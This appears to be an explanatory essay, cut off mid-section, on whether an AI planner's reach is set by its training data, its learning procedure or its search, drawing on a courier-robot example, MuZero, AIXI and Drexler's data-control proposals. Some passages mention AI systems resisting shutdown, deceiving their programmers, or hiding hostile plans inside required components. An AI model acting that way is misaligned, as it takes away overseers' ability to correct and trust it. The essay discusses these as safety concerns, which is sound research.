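# The argument that a planner's reach is set by its training data

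## What a planner, a world model and a learning procedure are

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. A chess program plans when it looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and a delivery robot plans when it works out a route. Early planners relied on rules that programmers wrote. Many newer ones rely on predictions that a machine-learning system has learned from data, and one search algorithm can then serve quite different tasks if it has predictions for each. On one account of this generality, the search is a fairly simple tool, and a system can pursue goals only where its training data gave it predictions good enough to plan with. If so, people who want to limit what an AI system can bring about might do better to limit what it learns from than how long it searches.

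That reading depends on dividing a system into three components. The *planner* compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and picks one to reach a goal that someone has set. Its procedure for doing this is its *search*. The predictions come from a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action in a given situation. A *learning procedure* produces the world model. It consists of an architecture (the form of the model, often a neural network) and the training algorithm that fits it to data.

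In symbols, a learning procedure L turns a dataset D into a model M = L(D). The model takes a situation s and an action a and returns a predicted next situation, s′ = M(s, a). Given a start and a goal g, the planner applies M repeatedly to candidate sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose predicted final situation is closest to g, which is the only step that uses the goal. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which the model returns probabilities over possible next situations. That model works from an internal summary of everything the system has observed so far, because a robot seldom sees all of its surroundings.

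### A courier robot in twelve rooms

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels along a row of twelve rooms and can move one room east or west at a time. Its logs come from months when it worked only in rooms 1 to 8, and they contain all fourteen moves between neighbouring rooms there (seven doors, each in both directions). Its learning procedure is simple: it copies each logged move into a table, which is the robot's world model. For example, the table gives room 4 as the result of going east from room 3. The planner is a route search that uses this table. It looks up which rooms the robot can reach in one move from its current room, then which it can reach with a second move, and so on until it reaches the goal or finds no new rooms.

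A delivery order names a start and a different goal, so the building allows 12 × 11 = 132 orders. The robot can serve 8 × 7 = 56 of them. The same search handles all 56, and only the goal changes from one to the next. This is *retargetable search*, search that accepts a new goal without having to be learned again. Each of the other 76 orders begins or ends in rooms 9 to 12. Suppose the robot is in room 1 and the goal is room 10. The search works its way to room 8, finds no entry for going east, and ends. By then it has gone through everything in the table, so a faster computer or unlimited time would not add a single order. (A robot with a tight limit on its search might serve fewer than 56, which is a separate matter.)

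If the learning procedure is also given logs of the last four rooms, including crossings between rooms 8 and 9, the table gains eight moves and all 132 orders become possible without any change to the search. If the new logs covered rooms 9 to 12 but contained no crossing between 8 and 9, they would add only the 12 orders that stay inside the last four rooms, because the other 64 require going through the door between 8 and 9.

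A planner's *reach* is the set of goals and situations for which it finds plans that work in the building. Here that is 56 orders with the old logs and 132 with the new. A route that exists only in the table does not count. *Coverage* is which combinations of situation and action occur in the data, and how often. If the robot stood in room 8 a thousand times but always turned back west, the logs cover room 8 but not "east from room 8". Real logs have this gap nearly everywhere. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *FIRM-WM* that each recorded run shows only the one future that followed, while a planner has to compare many actions that nobody took from that situation. Part of their remedy was to record extra runs that return to a common starting state and try different actions from it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also notes that learning a model and then planning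 with it works for fairly well-behaved systems whose data sufficiently cover the possible states and actions.

The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a plan extends, or over which reward counts. The longest trip inside the logged rooms takes seven moves, and travelling the length of the corridor takes eleven. The courier's table is exact, so a long plan is as trustworthy as a short one. But most learned models are slightly wrong at every step, and the errors add up along the plan. A common precaution, described in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), is to plan over the full horizon, carry out only the first few actions, look at the result and plan again.

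### The same parts in working systems

Researchers have built systems with all the parts of the toy courier. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained one on recorded sequences of images and actions, with no rewards and no description of any task. Their learning procedure fits a network of about 15 million parameters. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The other part takes that list and an action and predicts the list for the next image. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the desired outcome and tries out sequences of actions inside the model. It keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The model's parameters stay fixed during planning. Maes and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, including pushing a block into position and moving a dot between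 two rooms. They report limits broadly similar to the courier's, namely short horizons and a need for data with sufficient coverage. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026), which reuses the frozen model, describes plans of 25 steps, made up of five blocks of five.

Changing the goal in such systems is easy. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a planner that steered a dot toward a target and reversed the sign of its objective. Without further training, the planner then kept the dot away from a pursuer. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) let people state goals in ordinary language. Their planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks whose instructions and visuals were new to it, against an average of 22% for ten models that map images and instructions straight to movements. The system's link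 between words and images came from a model that others had already trained on video and language, so part of its reach came from a different kind of data than the robot recordings.

More search often helps in practice. *VPFlow* (2026) presents learned world models as a way to turn extra computing at decision time into better decisions, in contrast to methods whose quality is fixed once training ends. In the courier's building, extra computing can't improve decisions because the search already covers the whole table. The example is a limiting case that isolates what data contributes by making the computing needed for search negligible. We can't learn much from it about how data and search trade off when search needs a lot of computing.

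*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, distinguishes world models from planners by function. A world model is descriptive because it approximates how situations change in response to actions, while a planner is normative because it chooses actions to serve an objective. Either can be replaced while keeping the other. Chu, Zhang and colleagues also caution that "world model" means different things in different research communities. Computer vision researchers often use it for video generators, which may have no planner.

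The planner, the world model and the learning procedure have distinct roles, even when the code doesn't separate them. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of systems that combine planning with learning from reward, describes several ways these roles connect. A learned policy (a rule that maps situations straight to actions) or a learned estimate of how good a situation is can guide the search, and the search results can serve as training targets for that policy. MuZero, a game-playing program that searches in a model it has learned, works partly in this way. In such systems, some of the planner's apparent skill comes from training data. The roles are harder to separate in large language models, which learn by predicting text. Any comparison of actions they make generally happens in the same network that holds their knowledge, with no separate search routine that could be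 extracted and reused. Applying a result about a robot with an explicit planner to these models therefore requires further evidence.

### Guessing at room 9

The least realistic feature of the courier's table is that it makes no predictions about moves missing from the log. Suppose a second learning procedure looks for a rule instead of copying moves, and finds "east adds one to the room number, west subtracts one". The rule fits all fourteen logged moves as well as the table does. It also predicts that going east from room 8 leads to room 9, a move that isn't in the log. With this model, the planner proposes routes for all 132 orders, and they all work in this building, so its reach more than doubles on the same data. But the rule also predicts a room 13, which does not exist. If the corridor had ended in a stairwell at room 8, the planner would still have sent the robot east, toward the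 stairs.

A learning procedure's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions it uses to extend its predictions beyond its data. The term is not a criticism. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Every learner needs such a bias because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains, logic alone does not require any connection between seen and unseen data. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. If every possible way the world might be is equally likely, all learning procedures do equally well on average on cases outside their data. A procedure that succeeds does so because its assumptions suit the world it is in.

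Some guesses need stronger assumptions than others. If the logs were missing the move from room 4 to room 5 but included all the neighbouring moves, a learner could fill the gap by assuming that nearby rooms behave alike. The same assumption gives less support for guesses about room 9, which lies past the end of the data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that local regularity is not enough for extrapolation, which is global, so a learner that interpolates well may still extrapolate badly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the forces acting on the planets. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have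 been enough for it to predict the forces. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of solar systems, so its method of predicting orbits did not extend to forces.

The experiment closest to the courier example is by Sobal and colleagues, who also tested what happens when a door is missing from the logs. Their simulated world has two rooms joined by one door, and the agent has to reach a goal in the other room. In the ordinary dataset, about 35% of the recorded runs pass through the door. In a second dataset of the same size, none do, although the runs still visit both rooms. The planner's success rate was 79.6% with the first dataset and 34.4% with the second. A system that could only combine logged moves would have found no route, so the learned model must have extrapolated to movement through the doorway, accurately enough to succeed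 about a third of the time. Another method, HILP, succeeded 100% of the time with both datasets. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two situations reflects the number of steps between them, then learns to move in any chosen direction within that representation. It does not plan with a world model. Sobal and colleagues hypothesize that this structure let HILP succeed without examples of the door being used, but they tested only simple navigation tasks.

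Training data therefore sets a planner's reach only for a given learning procedure, because two procedures trained on the same data can generalize differently beyond it. This qualification may be smaller than it looks, since a procedure's bias can itself come from experience. A robot that had already learned forty office corridors would have good reason to expect a ninth room in this one, and an engineer who wanted to keep it out of rooms 9 to 12 would have to consider those forty corridors as well as this one.

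### Consequentialist capability and the question it raises

A courier's reach concerns parcels, but people concerned with risks from AI care about a broader ability. They call it *consequentialist capability*, the ability to bring about a chosen outcome by selecting actions for their predicted effects. (This differs from consequentialism in ethics, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results.) Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, distinguishes narrow from cross-domain forms of it. A chess program that searches far ahead reasons about consequences only on the board. A person can reason across domains, connecting a chess move to winning a tournament, the prize money to renting a car, and the car to fetching milk from the supermarket.

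Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns planning across domains. According to Arbital, strategies such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers arise from some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. Both seem necessary. A planner with no usable model of its operators, or of the computers it runs on, cannot choose actions for their effects on either, however well it plans chemical syntheses. If someone could confine planning to one domain, such as chemistry, society might get the syntheses without the deception or resistance to shutdown. That would be a considerable benefit, because the obvious alternative, building systems that do not plan toward outcomes at all, gives up much of what makes AI useful.

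Whether such confinement is possible depends on which component carries over when a system moves from one domain to another, and on what that implies for anyone trying to bound the system. The courier example doesn't answer even the first question, because when the last four rooms opened up, the route search and the procedure that copies logs into a table both carried over unchanged, and only the table had to grow.

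One answer is that the generality lies in the learning procedure, which can turn suitable data from almost any domain into a usable model, so whoever controls the data controls the reach. A rival answer is that search is itself a general skill, made up of habits such as breaking a problem into pieces and choosing which options deserve attention, so a system that has learned it in one domain starts well ahead in the next. A third is that the training data sets only a starting point, since a capable system can learn about new domains from documents, tools or its own experiments while in use. Another way to limit a system's reach is to leave the data alone and restrict how much the system may search.

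## The view that generality lies in the learning procedure

MuZero is a good test case for the idea that generality lies in the learning procedure, because its designers used one method for many games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, applied it to Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without giving it the rules, apart from which moves were legal in the current position. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules and already played the three board games at a superhuman level. On the Atari games, it set new records for mean and median score.

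### What MuZero carried from game to game

MuZero's world model is a neural network with three parts. The first turns recent observations into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and estimates which actions are promising (the policy) and how much total reward will follow (the value).

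The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring actions that have led to high values so far, that the policy rates highly, or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it calls the model, adds the position and updates the average values along the path back to the start. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the program picks its move at random, giving more weight to the actions the search visited most.

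Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same search, three-part design and training method for all 60 games. They trained the networks afresh for each game, so the weights trained on chess were not used for Go. A few settings differed between games. For example, the network received the last 8 board positions in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess (so that it could predict draws) and the last 32 frames in Atari. But the team tried to keep knowledge of particular games out of the search. Score ranges vary widely between games, and programmers could have given the search the maximum for each. Instead, MuZero rescales its values using the highest and lowest found so far in its search tree.

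The system that plays Go and the system that plays chess use the same search and the same learning procedure, so they differ mainly because of their experience. We can infer that the search and the learning procedure, given experience, were together enough for 60 games, but not which of them is the general part, because both were used in every game. Finding out requires changing one and keeping the other, as researchers have done in tests of MuZero's learned model.

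MuZero's learning procedure and training data are also hard to separate, because it trains on games that it plays itself, using the search and its latest network. In the notation M = L(D), the planner helps produce the dataset D. Anyone who wanted to limit MuZero's experience would have to control which games it can play, because there is no fixed dataset to edit.

A trained MuZero can't take a new goal the way the courier takes a new room number, even though the same search algorithm works for many games. Its network learns to predict reward, value and policy under one scoring rule, and its internal state need not keep information irrelevant to that rule. If someone wanted a chess-trained MuZero to keep its queen for as long as possible, whether or not it won, the network would have no value estimates for that aim and would probably need retraining.

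### The argument in steps

Since reuse alone doesn't favour the learning procedure over the search, the view needs an argument. A strong version goes like this:

1. A planner finds plans that work, other than by luck, only where its world model predicts the effects of actions well enough to tell better plans from worse ones.
2. The search contains nothing specific to any domain. Given enough computing, the same search works with any usable model.
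3. Two systems with the same search and enough computing therefore differ in reach only because their world models differ.
4. A learned world model is whatever the learning procedure makes of its data.
5. Some learning procedures produce usable models in a very wide range of domains when they receive suitable data.
6. So the learning procedure is what allows a planning system to become competent in many domains, and the data determine which domains those are.

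MuZero's results on 60 games support the claim that one learning procedure can serve many domains, but all 60 were simulations with a clear score and practice that was easy to generate in bulk (20 billion frames per Atari game in the main experiment). A learned model is, almost by definition, whatever the learning procedure produces from its data, but this covers only learned models. AlphaZero used rules that its programmers supplied to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game, so that part of its reach came from their knowledge of the games rather than from data.

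Most of the dispute concerns the claim that search contains nothing specific to a domain. This is nearly true of MuZero's code. But a search with limited compute has to skip most options, and MuZero's search chooses which to skip partly by using a policy it learned separately for each game. A defender of the view can reply that this policy is learned, as the view predicts, though a critic can answer that knowing what to skip *is* the skill of planning, however it was acquired.

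One objection to this view is that a system needs its search as much as its learning procedure, so the learning procedure shouldn't get the credit for generality. Defenders reply that information enters the system through learning, and that search adds no facts about chess or Go but only works out the consequences of what the model already contains. AIXI is the purest example of a system with this structure.

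### Planning with unlimited computing

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names its two key elements as universal learning and stochastic planning, meaning planning under uncertainty. The agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. In cycle k, it chooses its action by this rule:

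aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

W adds up the weights of all the programs that, given the agent's actions, print exactly the listed observations and rewards. Each program q represents one possible environment and runs on U, a universal computer, which can run any program. The weight of q is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The list includes the cycles that have already happened, so AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict its experience. W needs no extra term for chance because, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

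The rest of the rule is planning. The sum rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now through cycle m, the agent's horizon. Each Σ in the upper line averages over everything the agent might perceive in one cycle, weighted by W. Each max picks the best action for one cycle given everything perceived before it. The two alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next. The "arg" at the front means the rule returns the best action itself, not its expected reward.

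Suppose AIXI controlled the courier robot and had seen only rooms 1 to 8. A 200-bit program describes a corridor that continues to room 12, and a 203-bit program describes one that ends in a stairwell after room 8. Both programs fit the experience so far, and the shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight. If the robot then goes east from room 8 and finds stairs, AIXI discards the shorter program but keeps averaging and maximising in the same way.

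Everything specific to a domain therefore enters through W. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer treatment of AIXI, starts with an agent from decision theory and replaces the unknown true probabilities with a universal mixture, leaving the planning half unchanged. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the learning half makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments. Hutter reports that a practical approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

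AIXI shows that planning can be the same in every domain if computing is unlimited. It is much weaker evidence about real systems, because no computer can run it. Its planner looks simple because it examines every possible course of action, but its learner is equally crude, since it tries every possible program. With limited computing, both need shortcuts, and either set of shortcuts might be specific to a domain or hard to learn. The formula shows where knowledge of a domain enters, but not whether the planner or the learner would be harder to make general in a practical system.

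Even this ideal learner has an inductive bias, a preference for short programs, and the details of that bias can matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites proofs that a badly chosen universal prior (the weights AIXI gives to environments before any experience) can stop AIXI from ever converging to the best actions. For example, an agent that starts out nearly certain that going east from room 8 is disastrous might never try it, and so never collect the evidence that would correct it. Adding deliberate exploration can alleviate the problem.

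### Skill, data and speed of learning

Other researchers define intelligence in terms of the ability to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that high skill at a task tells us little about a system's general ability, because experimenters could produce any level of skill with unlimited training data or prior knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and receive the same experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

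Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product. A chess program is a product, and the intelligence behind it belonged to the researchers who wrote it. By the same distinction, MuZero's 60 trained networks would be products, and any intelligence would lie in the procedure that trained them.

This supports the view that generality lies in learning, and it explains why data might give people some control. Skill in a domain requires data or prior knowledge, so people can keep a system from acquiring the skill by withholding both. But a system with the right assumptions built in needs little data, and restricting its data alone might not limit its skills. Chollet himself rejects the picture of a mind as a blank network that gets all its skills from training data, and calls it a cognitive fallacy. He thinks the opposite picture, of a mind as a collection of special-purpose programs,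 is probably wrong too.

Efficiency is also hard to measure in practice. Chollet proposed a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a benchmark built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

More recently, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also emphasized learning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to stop aiming for "artificial general intelligence" and to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at any human task, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect world models to help, because a system that can simulate a new task can plan for it with few or no examples.

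Their definition is close to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, but they object to calling such a system general. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems and argue that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating on some tasks than by trying to handle all of them. They apply the same reasoning to planning. Many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so a planner gains by restricting the environments and goals it has to handle. This implies that good planners specialise too, which counts against the premise that one search serves every domain equally well.

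*AI Must Embrace Specialization* is a position paper and reports no experiments. It also emphasizes how fast a system learns rather than how much data it needs. A system that plays a million simulated games overnight learns quickly but uses a lot of data. Anyone who hopes to limit a system's reach by limiting its data needs to know how little data it can manage with, which can't be inferred from its learning speed.

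### Controlling what a learner knows

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, K. Eric Drexler (2015) turned the distinction between learning and knowledge into a safety proposal. He assumes a deliberately difficult situation in which AI systems can improve AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, and economic pressure ensures that people will use them before anyone has solved the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. He suggests producing a system that is extremely good at learning but knows very little, and then choosing what to teach it.

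To get such a learner, developers would use AI's ability to improve AI, but with the unusual goal of finding the smallest system that still passes a broad set of tests after suitable teaching. Size here can be measured by minimum description length (MDL), which is how compactly one can specify a system. A system under pressure to be small should lose whatever teachers can easily put back. Vocabulary is one example, because word lists are bulky and infants can learn language without already knowing any words.

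Detailed plans for acting on the outside world should disappear as well, since they depend on many particular facts that general learning doesn't need. If a hostile system hid such plans inside parts that the tests require, Drexler argues, distillation could build fresh, compact parts that do the same job, and developers could discard the old ones without understanding them. He also assumes that developers can start from an early saved version of the system that isn't yet working against them.

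Drexler's controls apply at different stages:

- Distillation controls what the learner contains at the start.
- Knowledge metering controls what information the learner receives.
- Checkpoint/restart controls what the system retains. Developers save its state, let it do a task and then restore the saved state, so nothing that it learned during one task carries over to the next.

In terms of M = L(D), distillation keeps knowledge out of L, metering selects D, and checkpoint/restart stops D from growing through use. An engineer who wanted to keep the courier in rooms 1 to 8 would need all three. Without distillation, the robot might start with what it had learned from forty other corridors. Without metering, it might receive logs from the last four rooms. Without checkpoint/restart, if it strayed past room 8, it could remember what it found there and go a little further each day.

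Copies of the distilled learner would then each study a different specialty, such as theorem proving or aircraft design, from material that people had audited. A second round of distillation could remove a specialist's ability to learn. Since narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, Drexler would combine them. In his engineering example, one module discusses and sketches the requirements with the user, and another translates them into a physical specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulation. A curator stores the good designs in a catalogue, so the system as a whole can gain experience with designs without accumulating other knowledge.

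The proposal is conceptual, and how well it would work depends on the kind of knowledge. Some facts are accidents of history that no reasoning could supply. A learner that has never encountered Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language, can't work out its vocabulary from other sources. Much of chemistry likewise depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. But Drexler expects a distilled learner to retain knowledge of mathematics and logic, at least implicitly. For informal knowledge of the world, he concedes that what a system could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". The tasks can also carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, which is one reason for the restarts.

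Drexler also warns that people could combine safe specialists into an unsafe system. Combining specialists can extend their reach quickly. In the courier's building, a robot whose model covers only rooms 1 to 8 can serve 56 orders, and one whose model covers only rooms 9 to 12 can serve 12. If a third device passes parcels through the door between rooms 8 and 9, the three together can serve all 132, although none of them has a model of the whole corridor. Drexler therefore says that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves. He also says that reasoning from ends to means forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning, so even a system that followed his engineering template could pose unacceptable risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the report, also described the range of safe applications as an open question.

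Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because of how well she learns, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. In people the two normally go together, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. In AI they are routinely separate, because each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. A system might therefore be a superhuman learner with almost no reach, or have enormous reach but be unable to learn anything more.

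The 2019 report also makes a general argument for controlling information. If information is absent from a system's inputs "in both training and use", it will be absent from the system's state and outputs too. Inference can blur this boundary, but only within limits, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The condition has to include use because a system that reads documents while it works receives inputs that may never have appeared in its training data. Drexler does not think that safety always requires ignorance. Elsewhere in the report he argues that developers can restrict a system to a task without restricting its knowledge of the world, and he gives translation as a task that benefits from broad knowledge.

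### Three claims about data and reach

The claim that training data determine a planner's reach could mean three things. It could mean that data are necessary, so a planner without information about a domain will only find working plans there by luck. It could mean that data fix reach for a given learner, so once developers have chosen the learning procedure and the search, the dataset determines what the trained system can achieve. Or it could mean that data fix reach for *any* learner, so a dataset has the same reach whatever learns from it.

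The claim that data are necessary is plausible if "data" includes every source of information about the domain, but false if the word means only a training dataset, since AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess.

The claim about a given learner follows from M = L(D). If L and D stay the same, so does the model, apart from random variation between training runs. If the search and its computing budget also stay the same, so does the system's reach at the end of training. A system like MuZero generates its own data, so the set of games it can play must be held constant instead of D.

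A dataset gives each learner a particular reach, but it does not follow that every learner gets the same reach from it. The courier's table and rule are a counterexample, as are the two methods that Sobal and colleagues trained on the logs with the missing door.

The Atari results also support this view, on a larger scale. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a second version of MuZero that returns to its old games, searches them again with its latest network and learns from the improved results. With 200 million frames of experience per game, its median score relative to human testers was 731%. Three earlier methods that learned without a world model scored 192%, 231% and 431% with the same amount of experience. Each system learned from games it had played itself, so the data were equal in quantity but not identical. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the learning procedure,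 because this version of MuZero uses search to get more out of its old games.

One limit applies to every learner. Suppose two buildings have identical logs covering the same eight rooms, but the archive lies beyond the east end of the corridor in one and beyond the west end in the other. Any learner then has the same information in both buildings. If the two buildings are equally likely, and the robot gets one attempt to reach the archive with no chance to look around first, no learning procedure can raise its chance of success above one half.

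Data therefore limit how reliably any learner can succeed across all the worlds that fit the data, but a learner whose assumptions happen to be right can still succeed in the actual world. A learner has a negligible chance of guessing an entire missing vocabulary, but "more of the same" is an easy guess for a ninth room and often correct. People who withhold data to limit a system need to consider how easily a learner could guess what they left out. If they have tested a dataset with one learning procedure and found that the resulting system stays within bounds, they need to retest the dataset when a better procedure comes along.

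## The view that search is a general skill in its own right

People often do well at jobs they have never done before. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues from this that planning itself is general in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, posted on the forum LessWrong (johnswentworth, 2022). He describes an organiser who found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. The organiser did most of these things only once and still did them decently. He had no chance to learn a separate way of planning for each, so he presumably has one way of planning that he can apply to almost any goal.

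### One procedure for many goals

johnswentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every problem, which would be computationally hopeless. It is also only part of problem-solving, which includes gathering information, building and updating models, and carrying out plans.

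Some people picture search as "babble and prune", which means proposing complete plans, discarding the bad ones and repeating. The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. If a plan has ten steps with four options each, there are 4¹⁰ complete plans, or about a million. If the planner can identify a point that the plan should pass through after five steps, it can search each half separately, which leaves only 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 candidates. Two planners that make identical predictions about every action can therefore achieve very different results with the same limited compute, if only one of them is good at finding halfway points.

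Someone planning a trip to the grocery store makes one choice at a time instead of listing complete trips. She notices that her calendar is tight but there are a dozen shops around, so she picks a free slot first and then a nearby shop. Then she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, and moves the trip to the end of the day.

The post's route-finding example is a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. A* ("A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, builds routes from Los Angeles to places in between and uses a rough estimate to decide which of them to extend. For each place n that it has reached, it calculates

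f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. It then extends the route with the lowest f. Suppose it has reached Sacramento after 385 miles and Phoenix after 370. Judged by distance travelled, Phoenix looks slightly better. But Seattle is roughly 625 miles from Sacramento in a straight line and 1,115 from Phoenix, so f is 1,010 for Sacramento and 1,485 for Phoenix. The whole drive to Seattle is only about 1,140 miles, so A* finishes without ever examining the roads beyond Phoenix.

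The straight-line estimate is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that guides a search. A planner doesn't have to learn it from past trips, because it comes from *relaxing* the problem, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem that remains and using the answer to guide the search for a full solution. If cars didn't have to stay on roads, the shortest route would be a straight line. The shopper also relaxed her problem when she thought only about time and left the shop, the freezer and the petrol for later. Relaxation can supply heuristics for many problems, so a search that uses it could be both general and efficient.

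A search of this kind can also call itself to solve a subproblem. Driving from Los Angeles to Sacramento, for example, is also a route-finding problem, so the same procedure can solve it with Sacramento as the destination. This works only if the search is retargetable.

johnswentworth argues that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a planner may not need new ones for every job. Straight-line distance is no help in moderating debates, but "find a time slot first" helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. It would do little for someone with plenty of free time. Goals pursued in the same environment share constraints such as physics, law and money, and the same few constraints tend to cause most of the difficulty.

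Accepting this reply means accepting part of the view that generality lies in learning. In the courier's corridor, the heuristic "move toward the goal's room number" works for all 132 orders, but it would fail in a building with randomly numbered rooms. A planner may need new heuristics in a new environment, and it needs information about that environment to get them. The more abstract methods of relaxing constraints and splitting a problem into smaller ones of the same kind could carry over.

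### Why training might produce such a search

Programmers can write A* by hand, but the post's more ambitious claim is that training will tend to produce general-purpose search inside neural networks without anyone programming it.

The main argument is that training favours compact solutions because more parameter settings implement them. If a network can solve its tasks using only some of its parameters, the others can take almost any value without doing harm. When the tasks are also varied, a compact solution can't store a separate answer for each, so it will tend to use a few general parts, such as a search and a way of generating heuristics. johnswentworth takes the core of this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. He adds that solving subproblems is so widely useful that training should favour a search that accepts new goals over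 one with a fixed goal.

Thane Ruthenis gave another reason in a comment on the post. Agents in the real world often meet situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and when failure is fatal, only those that can work out a new one survive. A further argument is that a system without search has to learn good actions from examples or a great deal of practice, while a system with search can work them out from what its world model already contains.

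If these arguments are right, a planner's reach might not grow in step with its training data. The post raises the possibility that a system could become more capable rapidly and across many subjects when it acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many heuristics. An engineer who approved the training data subject by subject could miss this gain, because it would not require any new subject.

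Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent (the usual way of training networks) doesn't select for search inside them, rejected the compactness argument. He understood training to favour small parameter values, not short descriptions. He also reasoned that if so many parameters were free to vary, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance dropped dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two already implies a lot of freedom, and that the freedom might lie in combinations of parameters, in which case people couldn't simply delete the unneeded ones. They did not settle the question, but Vendrov said the post had moved him substantially toward expecting something like A* to emerge, because general methods for producing heuristics exist.

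Vendrov thought the argument from subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. That reservation has weakened since 2022, because many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer and use their earlier output as input, so they can work on a subproblem and return to the main one.

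Other objections concern what search needs from the world model. Leon Lang pointed out that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction. A system has to represent the problem in a suitable form before it can tell which constraints it can sensibly drop. Similarly, a planner can treat the subgoal "get to Sacramento" as a separate problem only if its model lets it plan that part of the trip without simulating everything else. A network that predicts the next camera image from the current image and a motor command might be very accurate without dividing the world into useful parts. General-purpose search therefore needs a model with the right structure as well as accurate predictions, and in a learned system that structure has to come from the learning procedure and the data.

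Lang also asked whether babbling had just moved to a lower level, since a program that lists the open shops must still run through a database. johnswentworth agreed that some babbling remains, but said that it takes little effort once the problem is small, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones.

The post and its comments are conceptual arguments, and none reports an experiment showing that training produced a general-purpose search. They do make it plausible that planners differ in skill and that some of this skill has little to do with any one subject.

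### Yudkowsky's version and Ngo's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a stronger version in written discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. He treats the ability to steer outcomes as much the same skill in every subject. Human brains evolved while people made stone tools and outwitted one another, and the same kind of brain later took people to the Moon, although evolution never selected for rocket building. Yudkowsky similarly expects that training an AI system to solve sufficiently hard problems in one field will tend to make it good at finding workable plans in others. He thinks the search for such plans is where the danger lies, and that much of the danger remains even if the system only gives its plans to people.

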